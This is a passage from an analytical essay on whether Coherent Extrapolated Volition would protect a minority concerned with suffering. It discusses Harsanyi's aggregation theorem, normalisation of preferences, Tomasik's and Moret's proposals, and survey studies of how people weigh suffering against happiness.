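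However, the argument about fairness can justify too much, because anyone who believes in victims that other people do not recognise can use it. One programmer might add a right for simulated people, another for embryos, and another for insects or for the computational parts of the machine itself. Arbital's scenario avoids this difficulty by stipulating that the artificial people are sapient and that the 90% are hurting them. Real programmers would have to decide who can suffer, and how badly, before they had the machine's help.

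Yudkowsky's worry about error holds up better than his worry about taking over the world. A careless ban on severe suffering might forbid childbirth or mountaineering, or require the machine to get rid of every wild animal. The programmers could let humanity repeal the ban if it turned out to be a mistake, but then the selfish 90% would repeal it even if it wasn't. If the programmers make the ban permanent, they protect the victims from that majority but can no longer correct their own wording. That risk may be worth taking for a very narrow ban on deliberately torturing minds that are just like human minds. But such a ban would miss much of the suffering that concerns the minority, which is neither deliberate nor confined to humanlike minds.

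### What suffering-focused writers make of it

Brian Tomasik's main concern is to reduce suffering. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), he estimated how much suffering would result if human values shaped the future (a "human-inspired" AI) and if people lost control of AI (a "rogue" AI). He said the numbers were made up and the units arbitrary. Negative numbers stand for suffering, and positive ones for suffering prevented.

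| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and other parts of the AI that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Laboratory experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | |
| Wild nature that environmentalists preserve | | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
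| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Unexpected ways to create more universe, and more minds in it | −100 | −70 |
| Unexpected ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

In these estimates, the simulations that people value cause far more harm than the sadists do. Tomasik was thinking of things like violent video games with conscious monsters, or a simulated party where spiders eat insects on the ceiling. The people at the party are indifferent to the insects' suffering, though they don't want it to happen. He did not expect most simulations to contain intense suffering, but he thought people might run an enormous number of them. If he is even roughly right, the indifferent ninety-five are a better model of the danger than the selfish 90%.

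Tomasik expected human empathy to help in other places, for example by leading people to run fewer painful experiments than a rogue AI would and to design more humane algorithms. The human-inspired AI comes out slightly worse in the listed figures, but he wrote later in the essay that a first guess may favour it and that controlled AI seemed "more likely good than bad", which does not fit the totals very well. He also said that the estimates have huge error bars, so a difference of 18 units is not much evidence either way.

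He scored a list of projects out of 10 for their value to people who want to reduce suffering. He gave 2 to promoting cooperation on AI's values, with CEV as the example, mostly for practical reasons. He thought that individuals and groups would push for their own agendas, making anything better than a crude approximation to CEV unlikely, and he worried that promoting CEV would lead people to think it was likely. He also gave 2 to influencing the values of whoever might control AI, which he regarded as less cooperative.

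The low score is not a rating of a world that CEV would produce. Tomasik wrote that if CEV were likely, suffering reducers would have more reason to favour controlled AI. He evidently expected CEV to be better for them than the usual result of people competing for control, even though they would be a minority within it. Sotala and Gloor likewise thought that some AI safety work would also help prevent astronomical suffering.

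An attempt at CEV might still go wrong, and Tomasik was especially concerned about AIs that get human values almost right. Suppose the designers want the machine to create huge numbers of happy simulated people, but it leaves out some detail to save computing power, and the people it creates go mad. An AI with random goals would hardly ever do this, because its goals wouldn't involve making people, and humans who remained in control would notice and fix the problem. Tomasik thought the danger might be greatest when designers know enough to get close to human values but not enough to stay in control. Because CEV is such a complicated goal, a failed attempt at it could easily leave designers in that position.

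For this reason he gave the maximum score to research on AIs that "fail safe", meaning they would not spread suffering through space even if people lost control of them. For instance, designers might inhibit an AI from colonising space, or give it a goal of minimising something rather than maximising it. He gave the same score to research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering. But he warned that people who don't give priority to suffering might reject the fail-safe designs. He guessed that if an AI were going to kill everyone, most AI scientists would at least want it to fill space with life.

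## Does adding up many people's wishes favour indifference?

Tomasik expected AI scientists to want to fill space with life. If most people share that wish, CEV would have to combine many mild wishes for life with a few intense fears of suffering. Yudkowsky had some reason to hope that adding people's wishes together would bring out their kindness.

### Why goodwill might add up

Yudkowsky compared universal goodwill to laser light because it adds up, whereas opposing hatreds, such as those of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, cancel out. He also wrote that love obeys Bose-Einstein statistics while hatred obeys Fermi-Dirac statistics. Photons follow the first kind, so any number of them can share one state, which is how a laser produces a strong beam. Electrons follow the second kind, so no two of them can share a state.

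A simple model, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows how a faint sympathy that everyone shares could outweigh much stronger private wishes. Each of N people has a private wish about some question, with a strength of 1, and a coin toss decides whether the wish is for or against. Most of these wishes cancel, typically leaving a remainder of about √N, which is 10 for 100 people. If everyone also has the same faint sympathy for the victims, with a strength of e, these sympathies all point the same way and add up to N × e. This is larger than √N whenever e is larger than 1/√N. That threshold is 0.1 for 100 people but only about 0.00001 for 8 billion, where √N is about 89,000. If e were 0.00003 among 8 billion people, the sympathetic side would win more than 99 times in 100.

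On this model, humanity could be almost entirely selfish and still produce a kind result. But the model assumes that people's private wishes are independent, and people who share a religion or culture tend to want the same things. If humanity consisted of eight blocs of a billion people, each with a single opinion, their wishes would cancel much less completely. The shared sympathy would then need to be about 0.35 times as strong as the wishes it competes with.

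Hatreds cancel out only when they are mutual. People who enjoy tormenting simulated minds face no opposing wish from those minds, because the minds' wishes aren't counted. If ten nations despise an eleventh that despises them back, the hatred of ten nations is set against the hatred of one.

### Small pleasures add up too

The same arithmetic applies to anything people share. If each of 8 billion people has a sympathy of 0.001 for the victims of some practice and gets a benefit of 0.002 from it, the total benefit exceeds the total sympathy by 8 million. Their private wishes add up to only about 89,000, so they hardly affect the result. Adding up everyone's wishes therefore amplifies the small benefit, and it would do so just as reliably if the benefit came from something much worse.

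In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret argues that people have caused animals immense suffering for an almost negligible benefit. Moret's example is the pleasure of tasting meat. Few people who eat meat wish animals any harm, but each gets a small benefit from it, and their combined demand is enough to sustain a very large industry.

Shared indifference, by contrast, adds nothing to the total. If 8 billion people have exactly zero sympathy, the sum is still zero, and their private wishes decide the question more or less at random. A few people who do care could then tip the result. This is roughly the reason given on Arbital for expecting a small group to be able to protect animals when the majority has little to gain from hurting them. With a superintelligence's help, people might well be able to get meat, medicine and entertainment without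 hurting animals.

### Five against ninety-five

For the simulated worlds, the answer depends on how the machine combines people's wishes. One way is to rank the hundred people from strongest opponent to strongest supporter and do what the person in the middle wants. That person is one of the ninety-five and gains a little, so the machine runs the worlds. It would still run them if the five opponents were twice as horrified, or if there were forty-nine opponents.

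The machine could instead add up stakes. A person's stake in a decision is how much it matters to them, as a fraction of everything that matters to them, so it cannot exceed 1. If a minority makes up a share p of the population and each member has a stake of s, while each member of the majority has a stake of g in continuing, the sum forbids the practice only if

p × s > (1 − p) × g.

If the five care about nothing else, s is 1 and their total is 5. The ninety-five outweigh them if each has a stake of more than 5/95, or about 0.053. If the simulated worlds provide 1% of what matters in an ordinary life, the ninety-five's total is 0.95 and the five win. At 10%, the ninety-five's total is 9.5 and the five lose. These figures, like those in the table, are only illustrations.

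| Minority's share of the population | Largest majority stake the minority can defeat, if s = 1 | The same, if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

The last column is probably more realistic, because most suffering-focused views are pluralistic. Someone who also cares about friendship, knowledge and their own children will not have a stake of 1 in anything.

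Even people who care only about suffering face a further difficulty, because they have many kinds of suffering to oppose. If they oppose twenty practices equally, their stake in each is only 0.05. They can stop all twenty only if the majority's combined stake in them is less than about 0.053. A minority that objects to one cruel entertainment is therefore better placed than one that also objects to painful experiments, untouched wilderness and the colonisation of other planets.

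However, g measures only what people would lose by giving up the practice. If the machine can offer the ninety-five people worlds that are just as good but whose inhabitants feel no pain, g is close to zero, however much those people love their entertainment. A majority that enjoys absolute power over other beings, like the selfish 90% in Arbital's scenario, may not accept such a substitute.

### Harsanyi's theorem

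In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi presented a well-known mathematical argument for adding up preferences rather than following the middle person. He developed it in a 1977 book and used it to support utilitarianism. The argument concerns a moral observer who ranks outcomes on behalf of everyone, as the machine would under CEV.

Harsanyi assumed that the observer and everyone else make consistent choices between gambles, in the sense worked out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone who does this acts as though they had a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and preferred whichever gamble has the higher average. He also assumed that if all the individuals are indifferent between two options, the observer is too. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, call this condition Pareto Indifference. From these assumptions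 it follows that the observer's utility function W has the form

W = a1U1 + a2U2 + ... + anUn + b,

where U1 to Un are the individuals' utility functions, a1 to an are fixed weights and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

Alex Mennen applied this to CEV in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. He replaced Pareto Indifference with the conditions that the machine prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of options on which everyone agrees. Mennen argues that if the machine's preferences are consistent but don't amount to a weighted sum, it may make a choice that everyone thinks is worse.

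For example, Ann and Ben face three options. One gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, another gives Ben 1 and Ann 0, and the third gives each of them 0.4. Both would rather toss a coin between the two unequal options, which is worth 0.5 to each on average. A machine that scores every outcome by the utility of its worst-off person gives both unequal outcomes 0, so it also gives the coin toss 0. It therefore chooses 0.4 for each, although both object.

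Majority voting can also make everyone worse off. Suppose three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal gives two of them a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, and a different person loses each time. Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and everyone ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. A machine that added up the gains and losses would have rejected all three. Anyone who expects to sometimes be in a minority that feels strongly therefore has a reason to prefer adding up gains and losses over majority voting, and this may include most of the ninety-five.

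### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. A machine that gave the ninety-five a weight of 1 each and the five a weight of 0 would satisfy all of Mennen's conditions. A stricter condition would rule this out by requiring the machine to prefer any option that somebody prefers and nobody objects to. The five would then need some weight, though it could be tiny. A tiny weight is enough when the ninety-five are perfectly indifferent, because there is no opposing preference to outweigh. If the ninety-five gain even a little from what the five oppose, the size of the weight matters.

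The theorem is much more restrictive when nobody cares at all. If every human being is indifferent to the suffering of insects, Pareto Indifference requires the machine to be indifferent too. One objection is that a machine could harmlessly have a preference of its own where people have none. Mennen grants this for weak preferences but not for strong ones. A machine with a strong built-in wish to spare insects might have to choose between letting them suffer while slightly improving everybody's life and sparing them while making everybody's life slightly worse. It would spare them, even though everybody prefers the improvement. Many people would admire a machine that did this, so the example can also count as an objection to Pareto Indifference.

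Some of the minority have preferences that violate the requirement about gambles. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* sets out one part of this requirement, called continuity. If bliss is better than an ordinary life and an ordinary life is better than torture, then a gamble between bliss and torture with a low enough chance of torture must be better than the ordinary life. Someone who would refuse any chance of torture, however small, for any amount of bliss violates this condition, and no ordinary utility function can represent her preferences. One commenter on Mennen's post expected the extrapolation to make everyone's preferences rational before the machine combined them. For the person who refuses any chance of torture, that would mean giving her a rate at which happiness makes up for torture, although her view is that no such rate exists.

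Economists have also questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. Amartya Sen thought that Harsanyi's theorems merely represent preferences and have little ethical content. The utility functions in these theorems describe how people choose between gambles, so a cautious person's numbers may differ from a reckless person's even if their lives go equally well. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, based on the sum of individual utilities, and show that any observer who meets the theorem's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum. Even if this defence succeeds, it does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get.

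The original theorem also covers only one fixed list of preferences, so it does not require the weights to stay the same when people's preferences change. Designers could give people less weight once they adopt inconvenient values without violating the theorem. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a version that covers many possible lists.

Some people reject the theorem because it leaves no room for fairness. Arbital suggests tossing a coin when two people want different kinds of juice, and many people would think the toss better than choosing one juice outright. A machine that maximises a weighted sum may be indifferent between the toss and the better of the two outcomes, but it never strictly prefers the toss. A commenter made the same point with two agents, one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with staples. If they would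 otherwise fight, each with a 30% chance of winning, a 50/50 lottery leaves both better off, while giving everything to either one does not. Mennen replied that he expected no actual person to end up worse off, though he did not want to build this in as a rule.

### Putting everyone on one scale

Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten doesn't change their preferences, but it makes those preferences count ten times as much in a sum. So before the machine adds people's utilities, it needs a normalisation, a rule for putting different people's strengths of preference on one scale. Choosing this scale is equivalent to choosing the weights in Harsanyi's theorem.

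Ranking options would avoid the decision, but rankings don't distinguish someone who would die to prevent the simulated worlds from someone who mildly dislikes them. Kenneth Arrow also proved that no way of combining rankings meets a short list of fairness conditions and always gives a consistent result. An anonymous post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), used this theorem against Yudkowsky's proposal and cited a 1977 extension by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler to preferences that have strengths. Several readers replied that the extension applies only if the scale of each person's utilities has no meaning. If the machine starts with scales it can compare, it can add people's utilities.

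The usual worry about simple addition is the utility monster, a being that gets so much more out of everything than anyone else that the machine devotes the world to it. One commenter pointed out that people would have an incentive to become utility monsters, just as they have an incentive to stuff ballot boxes. Mennen would multiply a monster's utility function by a small number. But a member of the five who says that one simulated torture matters more to her than everything the ninety-five enjoy also looks rather like a utility monster, and the same remedy would remove most of her influence.

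Range normalisation is the simplest way to limit everyone's influence equally. The machine sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, and places the others in between. Nobody can then add more than 1 to any option, whether their preference is mild or desperate. But the scale depends on which options are available, as readers of the 2013 post noted. An invented example shows how much this matters to the five.

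The five value a ban on the simulated worlds at 0 and the worlds themselves at −10, while the ninety-five value the ban at 99 and the worlds at 100. A third option, a future with a ban but no new medicine, is worth −5 to the five and 0 to the ninety-five. A fourth, a future of vast torture, is worth −1,000 to the five and 0 to the ninety-five.

| Options on the list | Stake of each of the five | Stake of each of the ninety-five | Totals | Result |
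|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worlds and the ban | 1 | 1 | 5 against 95 | The worlds run |
| The same, with the future without new medicine | 1 | 0.01 | 5 against 0.95 | The machine bans them |
| All four | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 against 0.95 | The worlds run |

With two options, range normalisation is a majority vote. Adding the medicine as an option shows how little the ninety-five care about their entertainment, so the five win. But if the designers also add an option that nobody wants and the machine would never choose, the five lose again, because the simulated worlds now seem minor compared with the worst thing they can imagine. People with suffering-focused values are especially vulnerable to this effect, since a superintelligence could cause more suffering than anyone has ever experienced, and they care about all of it.

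Variance normalisation equalises the spread of each person's utilities instead of the distance between their best and worst options, so one terrible option among thousands affects the scale much less. However, it gives less power to people who concentrate on one issue. Suppose each of the five cares about a single yes-or-no question, and each of the ninety-five cares equally about a hundred independent questions, including that one. Under range normalisation, each of the ninety-five has a hundredth as much influence on the question as each of the five, so the five win by 5 to 0.95. The spread of a hundred independent questions is only ten times the spread of one, so under variance normalisation each of the ninety-five has a tenth as much influence, and the five lose by 5 to 9.5. They would win only if the ninety-five divided their attention among more than 361 questions.

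Yudkowsky shared the concern behind limiting everyone's influence. In a comment on the 2013 post, he imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend, so that nobody can be a utility monster. If each of the hundred people has 100 tokens, the five can bid 500 to stop the simulated worlds, but the ninety-five can outbid them by spending a little over 5 tokens each, which is the same break-even point as before. The auction also forces the five to prioritise, because tokens they spend on the simulated worlds can't be spent on wild animals.

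Yudkowsky thought people should perhaps be able to pay to prevent an outcome as well as to bring one about. If so, removing an option from the list can properly change the result, because it changes how much its opponents have to spend. This answers the complaint about changing lists when the options are real dangers. It is less convincing when the extra option is a future of vast torture that nobody has bid for, since the five need pay nothing to prevent it and it is not obvious why listing it should make them lose the ban.

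Equal influence would also go to people who want others to suffer, which is one of Thomas Cederborg's worries about normalised sums.

### Whose wishes go into the sum?

In all these calculations, the simulated people's pain counts only through the five. If a simulated person suffers a thousand times as much, the total changes only if somebody in the extrapolation base minds more than before, and a member of the five who already has a stake of 1 cannot add anything. Adding the simulated people to the base would change this. If ten were added, each with a stake of 1 in being released, the opposition would rise from 5 to 15, and the ninety-five would each need a stake of about 0.16 to win. If more than ninety were added, the ninety-five could not win even if they cared about nothing else.

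Moret proposes a change of this kind, called Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The machine would do what all sentient beings, present and future, would agree they want if they had thought for much longer in better circumstances. He includes any being with a non-negligible chance of being able to feel, which covers vertebrates, many invertebrates and possible digital minds. Even the simplest of them wants to have pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant ones, so in his view it has a volition to extrapolate. The machine would extrapolate from models of these minds, without altering the beings themselves.

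Moret argues mainly by analogy. Suppose the designers extrapolated only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built the machine. Men might come to care about women as much as themselves if they thought for long enough. Few people would accept this as a reason to leave women out, because it might turn out to be false. Moret thinks leaving out animals is even riskier, because people generally care more about those who resemble them, and factory farming shows how badly they will treat those who don't.

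He also thinks it is easier to cause suffering on an enormous scale among non-human beings than among humans. Copying a digital mind may take few resources. Wild animals can go on suffering without anyone maintaining the conditions that cause it, whereas human victims would resist, escape or stop having children. An animal or a digital mind may also be unable to tell anyone it is in pain.

### The dispute over mammals

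Yudkowsky left mammals out of coherent extrapolated volition partly because people might be wrong about mammals' moral importance, and partly because mammals' extrapolated wishes might be terrible. On Arbital he imagines animals that outvote humanity, have themselves raised to "God-Emperors" and rule over other suffering animals.

He notes that both of these worries would justify too much, since a project's contributors could also use them as reasons to extrapolate only themselves, trusting their extrapolated wishes to bring in the rest of humanity if that were right. He therefore relies mainly on the political argument. Including everyone now alive is a Schelling point, an obvious choice people can settle on without further negotiation. Other mammals do not sponsor the project and won't be angry if it leaves them out.

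But Yudkowsky includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, who don't sponsor the project either. Ignoring powerless living people seems to him more like being a jerk than ignoring the dead does, and he adds that they will be present in the future and that their relatives might take offence. Moret replies that animals are just as powerless and will also live in that future, and that people in earlier centuries might have found it natural to leave out many powerless humans. Of Yudkowsky's reasons, only the possible offence to relatives clearly separates an infant from a pig, and it is a rather weak basis for deciding whose suffering counts.

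Counting only living humans may not be the obvious choice. A comment on Arbital describes people who would instead count every creature that a machine can extrapolate, count everyone who has ever lived, or weight people by their present influence. The commenter adds that giving everyone an equal vote is an odd way to avoid conflict, because it takes away most of the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who could stop the project. In *CEV*, Tomasik objects more generally that every boundary brings in the values of whoever draws it, and asks why the machine shouldn't also count people who might have been born, or beings that want to maximise suffering.

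Moret responds to the fear of terrible wishes by arguing that predators may want to hunt, but their prey would be in the extrapolation base too, and he thinks the desire to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. This answer is plausible if the machine adds up strengths of preference. It is weaker under range normalisation, which scales each being's preferences to the same range, because the wish to hunt might then count for as much as the wish to escape.

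The worst difficulty for Moret's proposal is that people can create new voters. If the machine tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with trivial wishes, satisfy those, and ignore everyone else. Mennen assumed a fixed population partly to avoid such incentives. Moret would count only the beings that exist at the moment of each decision. Those beings decide which minds to create next, knowing that the new minds will count in later decisions, and he expects them to know better than to create vast numbers with trivial wishes.

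For the simulated worlds, this rule ought to discourage the ninety-five from creating victims who would immediately gain a say and demand their release. But it doesn't prevent them from first creating a thousand contented digital minds who love the entertainment. Moret assumes the existing voters would not want this, but an indifferent majority might. His rule also lets the suffering begin before the victims have a say, although he says the machine would then almost certainly stop it.

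Moret is not sure that anyone should try to build his version. A machine that values digital minds would be more likely to create them than one that cares less about them, and it might create enormous numbers and fail to recognise their suffering. An error that reversed its goal would be even worse, because the machine would work against the wishes of every sentient being. And if other powerful people strongly prefer ordinary CEV, fighting them over animals could provoke a backlash that leaves the animals worse off.

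### When indifference wins

Pure indifference carries little weight when wishes are added up. If the ninety-five have no preference, the five prevail under any weighting that gives their wishes some weight, and they would probably prevail against any practice with a cheap and harmless substitute. They lose if the machine counts people rather than weighing how much they care, or if ninety-five small benefits add up to more than the five's limited stakes. Those stakes can shrink to almost nothing if the list of options includes horrors far worse than the one in question. If nobody in the base cares, the victims lose under all of these rules unless they have a say themselves.

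Wild animals may be the hardest real case for the minority, because people who love wilderness usually want it with its predators and parasites, and a harmless substitute would not satisfy them. Tomasik lists these wilderness lovers among those whose wishes he would not want in the sum, along with people who want to spread life through the universe regardless of suffering. A commenter on his essay replied that far more people care about animals' feelings than about the beauty of brutality in nature, and that they care more strongly. The commenter added that the same people who buy meat from cruel farms also pass laws against cruelty to animals. Another commenter answered that hundreds of organisations work to preserve the environment and almost none work to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

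Both observations could be true. Concern for animals may be widespread but faint, and love of wilderness may also be faint but much better organised. Adding up people's wishes would magnify whichever feeling is slightly stronger on reflection, so a small change in the average person's considered feelings could decide the fate of every wild animal. Tomasik became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV in 2013 and 2014, though he remained apprehensive about what it might conclude. He reasoned that cooperation means giving up some of what one wants to avoid getting nothing.

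## Would reflection enlarge or shrink the minority?

The minority of five in a hundred is hypothetical. Surveys give some idea of how people weigh suffering today, but CEV counts wishes only after extrapolating them, and by then the minority might have grown to fifty in a hundred or disappeared.

### Giving suffering some extra weight

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants, mostly Americans recruited online. In one, they asked people to imagine a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some always extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest always extremely unhappy, as if under torture. Asked what percentage would have to be happy for this world to be better than no world at all, participants answered 76% on average. A second group imagined a world in which everybody has both kinds of experience, and their average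 answer was that people would have to be happy 75% of the time. On average, the 474 people in the two groups therefore required about three times as much happiness as suffering.

Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. To check, the researchers told another 278 people that the happiness and the suffering were both mild and equal in strength, so that anyone who had an hour of each would call the two hours neutral overall. The average answer fell to about 61% happiness, or roughly one and a half parts happiness to one part suffering. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants chose either 50% or 51%. Many people seem to give suffering some extra weight, but the weight is modest and a large group gives none.

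The extra weight on suffering disappeared when the researchers asked about adding one person to a world. Participants thought adding an extremely happy person improved the world about as much as adding an extremely unhappy one made it worse, whether the world was empty or already held ten billion people. The extra weight reappeared when 789 people compared civilisations of different sizes. They cared more about keeping a miserable civilisation small than about making a happy one large, and they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Some mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out.

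People who want three happy people for each tortured one would rarely side with the five about a mostly happy future. They would approve of a world in which a fifth of the population is tortured. If one mind in a million is in torment, they would judge that future as a classical utilitarian does. Both would like to remove the torment if that were easy, but only people whose ratio is above a million to one, or who accept no ratio, would rather give up the whole future.

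The simulated worlds differ because nobody needs a high ratio to object to torturing someone for the pleasure of a good film. The ninety-five fail to object because they have little or no concern for the simulated inhabitants. Reflection could therefore help the five by making people weigh suffering more heavily or care about victims they now disregard. The second change would help the simulated people more. Caviola and colleagues asked about human populations, so their results bear mainly on the ratio.

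### Refusing any exchange

Some people refuse every ratio, at least when they answer certain questions. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which the psychologists Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and all but one said no number of beneficiaries would be large enough. But many people think it wrong to hurt a bystander for other people's benefit, whatever they think of the resulting world, so they could refuse to press the button without wanting a superintelligence to stop everyone else from pressing it.

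Other questions avoid this difficulty by asking people about their own lives. Magnus Vinding, in *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, cites a survey by Tomasik in which about 45% of 99 people would not accept even one minute of extreme suffering for any amount of happiness. Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) reports what 1,090 followers of the blog said they would selfishly prefer. One question asked how certain of going to Heaven they would need to be before they preferred a world with Heaven and Hell to one in which death is the end. Of the respondents, 320 demanded complete certainty, and 69 would have preferred the world with Heaven and Hell even if they were certain to go to Hell. One reader commented that he would need only about 60/40 odds for some depictions of Hell, because they sounded fairly entertaining.

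The 320 resemble the person who refuses any chance of torture for any amount of bliss. But Hell is usually supposed to last forever, and they might accept a risk of something shorter. They were also choosing for themselves. Someone who would never risk Hell may not care what happens to simulated strangers, and would then give almost no weight to their torture.

A study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues also describe, comes closer to measuring moral views. He asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought it was morally relevant whether the child's life would be full of suffering and whether it would be full of happiness. Only 15% thought the suffering mattered but the happiness did not. Even they might count the happiness of people who already exist, which a strong negative utilitarian would not. So people who give suffering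 overriding moral weight are probably much rarer than people who would refuse to undergo a minute of torture.

### Why a survey cannot reveal an extrapolated volition

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. According to Vinding's critique, Caviola and colleagues asked 172 people in a pilot study about a new world containing ten people who generally suffer. Participants said how many generally happy people it would need before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was a hundred happy people for each suffering one, compared with about three to one in the main experiment, where the suffering was as bad as torture.

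Vinding was replying to the philosopher William MacAskill, who reports in *What We Owe the Future* the study's finding that people judge adding happy and unhappy newcomers symmetrically. Vinding thinks the study as a whole shows that people care more about suffering. Both men have thought about these questions for years, and they draw different conclusions from the same data.

Another experiment shows that the answers may reveal little about a person's underlying values. Caviola and colleagues gave 356 people a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). Each person considered one of four worlds. The last column below shows how many times as much as a unit of happiness a unit of suffering would have to count for the two to balance at the average answer. That column is not from the study.

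| Level of the happy people | Level of the unhappy people | Average share that must be happy | Implied weight of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 2.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 1.8 |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | about 160 |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | about 0.05 |

People look extremely averse to suffering in the third row but callous in the fourth, where they would let 18% of the population endure the worst suffering imaginable while everyone else felt very slightly better than neutral. A classical utilitarian who took the scale literally would require more than 99% to be happy. Participants probably chose a percentage that sounded reasonable instead of multiplying intensity by the number of people.

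Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, proposed testing whether people have a stable ratio by giving about thirty thought experiments to a few hundred effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In one, participants might estimate how many people a utopia must contain to make up for 100 others in extreme suffering. If someone who gives high numbers in fifteen of the cases also gives high numbers in the rest, that person may really have a general ratio. The Slate Star Codex survey had tested for something similar among the blog's readers and found significant but weak correlations between answers to most of its questions.

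Althaus expected many people's ratios to fluctuate over years or even weeks, and doubted that happiness and suffering have objective units. He still thought that making up numbers and reasoning from them is often better than making up the whole decision. David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, called the work of Caviola and colleagues a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think.

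Even with the best questions, surveys measure only people's present opinions. If a survey asked Fred which box he wanted, he would say box A. Surveys about the weight of suffering have the same limitation, because most respondents have never been tortured or met a digital mind, and have thought about the matter for only a few minutes.

In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues told some of 461 participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to think "long and hard". Everyone compared a small population with a much larger one whose members were less happy, or less unhappy. Those told to think hard paid more attention to the total amount of happiness or suffering and less to the average. The shift was small, and the researchers found no sign that it differed between happy and unhappy populations, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer thought would raise or lower the weight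 people give to suffering.

### What could change people's minds

Better knowledge of extreme suffering would probably enlarge the minority. People who felt a minute of torture might never again think a film's worth of pleasure could justify it. But an even-handed extrapolation would also introduce them to extreme bliss, perhaps of kinds no human has felt, and some might decide it was worth a great deal of pain.

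Even full knowledge of what extreme suffering and extreme happiness feel like might not settle how to weigh them against each other. An essay on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, defends the view that the two are incomparable, and that preventing suffering takes priority for moral reasons rather than because suffering is inherently stronger. If so, two people could agree on exactly what torture and bliss feel like and still disagree about whether to accept torture for the sake of bliss.

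People would also notice their biases. In a study that Caviola and colleagues cite, people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Anyone who corrected this error would care more about huge numbers of distant victims, but also about huge numbers of happy beings. The same correction that makes people take simulated torture seriously could therefore persuade them to accept it for the sake of an enormous utopia. Each side could also use evolution to explain away the other's intuitions. Our ancestors may have feared injury more than they valued any single pleasure because an injury could kill them, and they may have thought life worth its pains because those who thought otherwise left fewer descendants.

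Life in a rich and mostly happy civilisation could make suffering seem negligible. Caviola and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. In the same way, a billion tormented minds might seem a minor flaw in a population of a billion billion. Careful thought should help the minority here, because this preference for proportions over numbers weakens when people reflect.

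Abundance might also make people more generous. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about what is good. Once people have everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could lead them to use most of what they own for that purpose. They find the argument only moderately convincing. Billionaires already have more than they can easily spend on themselves, yet by the essay's estimate they give away only about 6% of the income their wealth could produce. Some people may also have selfish wishes with no natural limit, such as a desire to own more and more galaxies.

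Finally, people might learn about the suffering and choose to get rid of the distress it causes them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced technology to let people change their own natures dramatically. One of the ninety-five might prefer a calmer temperament to giving up the simulated worlds, and an exhausted member of the five might want the same relief. CEV is supposed to respect people's hopes about what they will become, such as Fred's hope to hate nobody. That includes both a hope to be kinder, which could enlarge the minority, and a hope to be less troubled, which could shrink it.

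People have moved in both directions. In one of the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), the writer recalls having reasoned that death is tragic because it leaves less sentient life in the world, and that failing to create someone must be tragic for the same reason. He now thinks that reasoning contains a hidden mistake. He argues that death is bad because of the suffering and frustration it involves, and that failing to create someone need not involve either.

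A reader of Slate Star Codex changed his mind in the opposite direction on a much milder question. Asked to choose between dying painlessly and working sixteen hours a day as a McDonald's cashier for the rest of his life, he first wanted to die. After some thought he chose the job, because he could still talk to his co-workers and listen to music while cleaning up. Neither case is strong evidence about people in general, but in both the person changed their mind by thinking the question over.

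### Would the right view win anyway?

Yudkowsky replies to the five that they need no special protection if reflection would lead everyone to share their view. The machine counts extrapolated wishes, so a view that everyone would accept after enough thought would not count as a minority view. He relied on this reasoning when he left other mammals out of the extrapolation base.

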